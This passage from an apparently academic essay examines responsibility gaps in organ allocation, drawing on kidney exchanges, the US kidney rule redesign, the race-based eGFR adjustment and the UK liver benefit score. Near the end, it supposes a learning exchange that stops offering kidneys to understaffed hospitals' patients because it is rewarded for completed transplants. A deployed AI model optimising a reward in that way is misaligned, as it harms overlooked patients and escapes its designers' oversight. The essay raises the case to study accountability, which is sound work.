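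Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's own method combines the two. Researchers ask people which facts about patients should and should not matter, tidy up the list, and check it with new participants. They then ask people to choose between patients when those facts conflict, train a model of each person's choices, and try to correct the model for common mistakes. For example, if people choose differently after learning more about the patients, their earlier choices probably depended on ignorance. If a fact matters to them only when they compare nine facts at once, they may have been confused. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had not yet tried all of these corrections.

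They answer several objections. Leaving race out of the data may not prevent racial bias, because postal codes and other facts are correlated with race. They suggest comparing the chances of patients who differ only in race and correcting any difference. They also respond to the worry that software would replace doctors, saying "The doctor still has to decide." A surgeon can be more confident if the software's answer matches his own, and has a reason to think again or ask for help if it doesn't.

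Critics also fear that people who rely on such software will lose their own moral skills and fail to notice its mistakes. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call these dangers overblown and think the benefits outweigh them, but they give little argument for this. The danger of missing a mistake seems greatest in their own example, because a tired surgeon with only a few minutes to decide has little chance to catch one.

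Their proposal does not address who deserves blame for an allocation, though the software could affect the answer. A surgeon who ignores the software's warning is a little like John, who ignored the sign above the treadmill button. *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* examines public acceptance of AI in this role instead, and 69.2% of the 172 people in its UK pilot survey found it acceptable. Using a kidney exchange to test theories of blame is a separate proposal and needs its own defence.

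### What an exchange offers

One advantage is that the exchange's objective is written down, so an investigator can read the points table and work out what the program was supposed to maximise.

The investigator can also rerun the program with different points. Suppose it matched P with Q, and both transplants earned extra points because the same hospital had registered both pairs. If the investigator removes those points and the program matches P with R instead, the original match depended on them. Rerunning the program is simpler than replaying a conversation between AI agents, because the match depends only on the stored records, the points and the solver's settings.

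We also know who missed out. R's patient is in the records, so an investigator can ask what would have had to change for that patient to be matched. This works only for people who joined the exchange. In Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, Robinson, who studies how institutions govern software, points out that many patients struggle to get onto the ordinary transplant waiting list. Similarly, if a hospital never tells a couple about the exchange, rerunning the program will not show that they missed out.

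Lives depend on the outcome of a kidney exchange. Committees, engineers, hospitals and donors all contribute to that outcome, so an exchange can involve the kind of divided decision that produces collective gaps. The definitions also give different results, as the calculations for P, Q and R showed.

Verdicts about blame are harder to check. A rerun can show whether the hospital points changed the match, but not whether the committee deserves blame for including them. Researchers could describe the case to the public and see which definition best predicts people's judgements, as Gerstenberg and Lagnado did with the counting game. But those judgements could be wrong, so the definition that best predicts them may not be the right one.

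### Rules that people can read

The most obvious objection is that the program in the American national exchange follows fixed, published rules and does not learn. Matthias thought such programs did not threaten responsibility, so a responsibility gap in this exchange could not be the kind he described.

An exchange could instead learn its points from data, as Freedman and colleagues' program learned its tie-breaking scores from a survey. Researchers could then run a version with fixed points and a version with learned points on the same patients. If the same people were equally to blame for the losses in both versions, learning would not have created the gap. But points that the program learns once and never changes can be tested before use. Matthias's elevators kept learning after delivery, so a full test would need an exchange that also keeps learning during use.

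A different reply is that even fixed rules can have effects nobody expected. Three disputes over transplant rules show how far this reply succeeds. The disputes concern organs from dead donors, so the rules are used to rank patients for one organ instead of to find swaps. As in an exchange, though, a formula helps determine who gets a transplant.

### Ten years to rewrite a kidney rule

In a talk for Data & Society, a research institute, Robinson describes the redesign of the American rules for allocating kidneys from dead donors, which took about ten years. One early proposal was to give each kidney to whoever would gain the most years of life from it. A separate organisation, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, simulated this and found that the share of transplants going to people in their twenties would have tripled, while the share going to people over 50 would have fallen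 by about half.

At a public meeting in Dallas in February 2007, a 54-year-old traffic engineer named Clive Grawe objected to the proposal. He had an inherited disease that was slowly destroying his kidneys, and he argued that the proposal would punish him for looking after them so well that he did not need a transplant until he was older. The planners abandoned the proposal.

They then considered matching most kidneys to patients of a similar age to the donor. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) reports that the federal government thought this would violate the Age Discrimination Act. Under the rules that took effect in December 2014, the youngest and healthiest patients have priority for the best fifth of the kidneys, and waiting time largely decides who gets the rest. The rules also count waiting time from the start of dialysis. Before, it began when a patient joined the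 list, which favoured people with better access to healthcare. After the change, the gap between racial groups in the chance of a transplant narrowed considerably.

The people who made these choices had to defend them in public. Patients, donors and their families must hold at least a quarter of the seats on the board that approves the rules. Robinson expects that people will still decide what an algorithm should do, however complicated it becomes: "there's always a whiteboard somewhere."

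But the planners largely overlooked geography. The system offered organs within fixed zones first, and Robinson found hardly any discussion of the zones in thousands of pages of documents. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, who urgently needed a lung in New York, sued because a lung from nearby New Jersey could go to someone there who was farther from the donor than she was. Within days, the courts forced the network to replace the zones with circles around the donor's hospital.

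The planners overlooked the problem with the zones, but they could have foreseen it because it was easy to see on a map. Holman's lawsuit made the network answer for it after ten years of consultation had failed to do so.

### A formula that delayed Black patients

Doctors estimate kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. Laboratories used to report two estimates, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, because studies had found higher creatinine levels in people who identified as Black (HCPLive, 2026). The estimate for Black patients was about 16% to 18% higher, according to ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates*.

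This could delay a transplant. Suppose patients start to earn waiting time when their estimate falls to 20. A white patient with an estimate of 18 qualifies, but a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level has an estimate of about 21 and does not qualify until their kidneys get worse.

This adjustment is closer to the problem of many hands than to a hidden effect of a learning machine, since laboratories printed both numbers. Researchers had derived the formula, laboratories reported the results, hospitals relied on them, and the transplant network allowed the adjustment.

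The network banned the adjustment in July 2022. According to OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, its board voted unanimously in December 2022 to restore the waiting time patients had lost. Hospitals had to find the affected patients, correct their records and notify them. UNOS gave hospitals until 3 January 2024 to confirm that they had done so.

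epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026) summarises a study of the results. By June 2025, more than 21,000 patients had regained waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years. Among Black patients, the study linked the policy to a short-term increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings. The network updated the hospitals' duties again in OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025), which took effect that September.

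The network and the hospitals therefore answered for the delay by trying to repair it, without having to decide who was to blame. The repair came too late for anyone who had died before January 2023. It also set back other people who need a kidney, because a patient who regains 1.7 years moves ahead of them.

### A liver score that favoured older patients

In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ allocation in the UK, began using a Transplant Benefit Score to offer many livers to particular patients. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* explains that the score is calculated from 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. It combines predictions of how long the patient would survive with and without a transplant. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe building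 the statistical models for these predictions from past patients' records, so the score's weights were learned from data.

The score counts only the benefit over the first five years, which can put younger patients at a disadvantage. Suppose an older and a younger patient would both survive those five years with a new liver. Without one, the older patient would probably live one year and the younger three. The older patient therefore gains four years and the younger two, so the older patient gets priority, even if the younger one could have lived another 40 years after the transplant.

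BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote the liver specialist Palak Trivedi in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* as saying that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC in reply that difficult decisions have to be made and that the system saves lives.

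NHS Blood and Transplant's own figures are mixed. According to its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, 10% to 11% of adults before the scheme died on the list, or left it because their condition had worsened, within a year of joining. Afterwards, the proportion was between 6% and 12%, depending on the year.

Of the three disputes, this is the closest to Matthias's examples, because nobody chose the weights one by one. But Narayanan and colleagues point out that people can see how such a system behaves without understanding how it works inside. Even if the designers did not foresee the effect on younger patients, they could have found it by entering the same test results for a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old and comparing the scores.

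Ordinary software mistakes can also have unexpected effects. When NHS Blood and Transplant launched new kidney and pancreas schemes on 11 September 2019, it accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme. This altered the number of patients who appeared as candidates for a liver, and staff removed the change eight days later.

It is less clear who answered for the score. NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) states that its Liver Advisory Group wrote the allocation policy, but the committee that used to approve it was disbanded in 2020, and another group now approves it. A family who wanted an explanation from the original approvers would have to track down the committee's former members.

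Patient groups also complained in PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) that it was unclear how much weight each fact had in the score. An official review later recommended that the scheme stop using age as an unadjusted factor and introduce an appeals process. The charity PSC Support backed both changes in *NLOS*, but noted that the organisation had gone more than five years without making other agreed adjustments.

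The review was complete by December 2025. In *Medical Director Bulletin*, Manas (2025) announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the work to implement it. Rowe appears to be the critic who co-wrote *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023). Outside pressure has since changed another of the organisation's rules. On 2 December 2026 it said it would give children higher priority for adult donor hearts, after complaints from doctors and families described in *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (The News International, 2026).

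All three disputes support the reply that readable or fixed rules can have effects that their authors miss. They do not support Matthias's stronger claim that the makers could not have foreseen those effects, because simulating the rules, looking at a map or comparing two patients would have revealed them. An exchange with similar rules is therefore a better test of claims about negligence and divided responsibility than of claims about unpredictable machines.

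### When somebody has to lose

Another objection is that a patient can miss out on a kidney even if nobody did anything wrong. If there are too few kidneys, somebody has to go without, and we learn little about responsibility gaps from a death that nobody could have prevented. Even where the exchange had a choice, it may have been the kind of tragic choice for which Danaher would welcome a gap.

An investigator can trace some avoidable losses to a mistake. Suppose R's patient misses out, and the investigator uses the solver to find a solution that matches R as well as every patient who got a match. If each patient's points are positive and do not depend on the donor, that solution has a higher total than the one the program chose. A correct program with accurate records would have found it, so the loss must have come from a mistake, such as somebody entering the wrong blood type for R's donor.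 In the American exchange a few points do depend on the donor, so the investigator would also have to check that these did not explain the result.

If no such solution exists, helping R would have meant taking a match from somebody else. R may still have a complaint if R lost for a bad reason, such as the committee preferring Q only because Q's hospital found the paperwork easier. Rerunning the program can reveal that reason but cannot show whether it was good enough, so this part of the test needs a separate view about fairness.

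### The power to refuse

Hospitals and patients can refuse a match, which suggests that a person, not the program, makes the final decision. In the liver scheme, the patient's surgeon also decides whether to accept an offer, according to British Liver Trust's *New system for allocating livers for transplant is now live*. Repeated offers are not unusual. In the scheme's first 90 months, 69 patients each received at least 11 offers of a liver, and one received 34.

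But a surgeon who can refuse a match cannot choose a different one. Q's surgeon can turn down the swap with P, but cannot give R the kidney. R's surgeon has no offer to accept or refuse, and may not know that R nearly got one. In the liver scheme, by contrast, if one surgeon refuses a liver, the organisation can offer it to another patient. Surgeons' power to refuse therefore leaves more room for a responsibility gap in a kidney exchange than in the liver scheme.

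The objection is stronger about supervision. Matthias worried about machines that act too quickly for anyone to stop them, but American hospitals have days to consider a match, so if they approve a bad one, the program's speed is not the reason.

### Proposing and acting

The last objection is that an exchange's program only produces a list. Unlike Matthias's robot dog or Sparrow's aircraft, it changes nothing until people act on that list.

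I think this objection is correct for existing exchanges, but it would not apply to an exchange whose program sent out offers itself and kept adjusting its priorities to produce more transplants. Such a program might learn that a hospital with too few staff often refuses matches, and stop making offers to that hospital's patients. R's patient could then miss out because of a rule that nobody wrote and that did not exist when the designers tested the program.

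Researchers could simulate such an exchange without putting patients at risk. It would be closer to what Matthias had in mind, though his critics could still say that the designers should have expected a program rewarded for successful transplants to avoid difficult hospitals. The false tip in Philadelphia is a real example of software acting by itself, but the model could send it without learning anything new after its release.

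| Claim | Can an existing exchange test it? | What a fuller test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing a decision can leave nobody able to prevent a harm | Yes | Nothing more |
| Definitions of responsibility disagree about the same facts | Yes | Nothing more |
| People can overlook the effects of rules they wrote | Yes | Nothing more |
| Learned weights make harm harder to foresee | Only by comparison with a version that learns its points | The same patients under fixed and learned points |
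| Nobody can foresee what a machine will do if it keeps learning | No | A system that learns while in use |
| A machine can act before anyone is able to stop it | No | A system that acts without waiting for approval |
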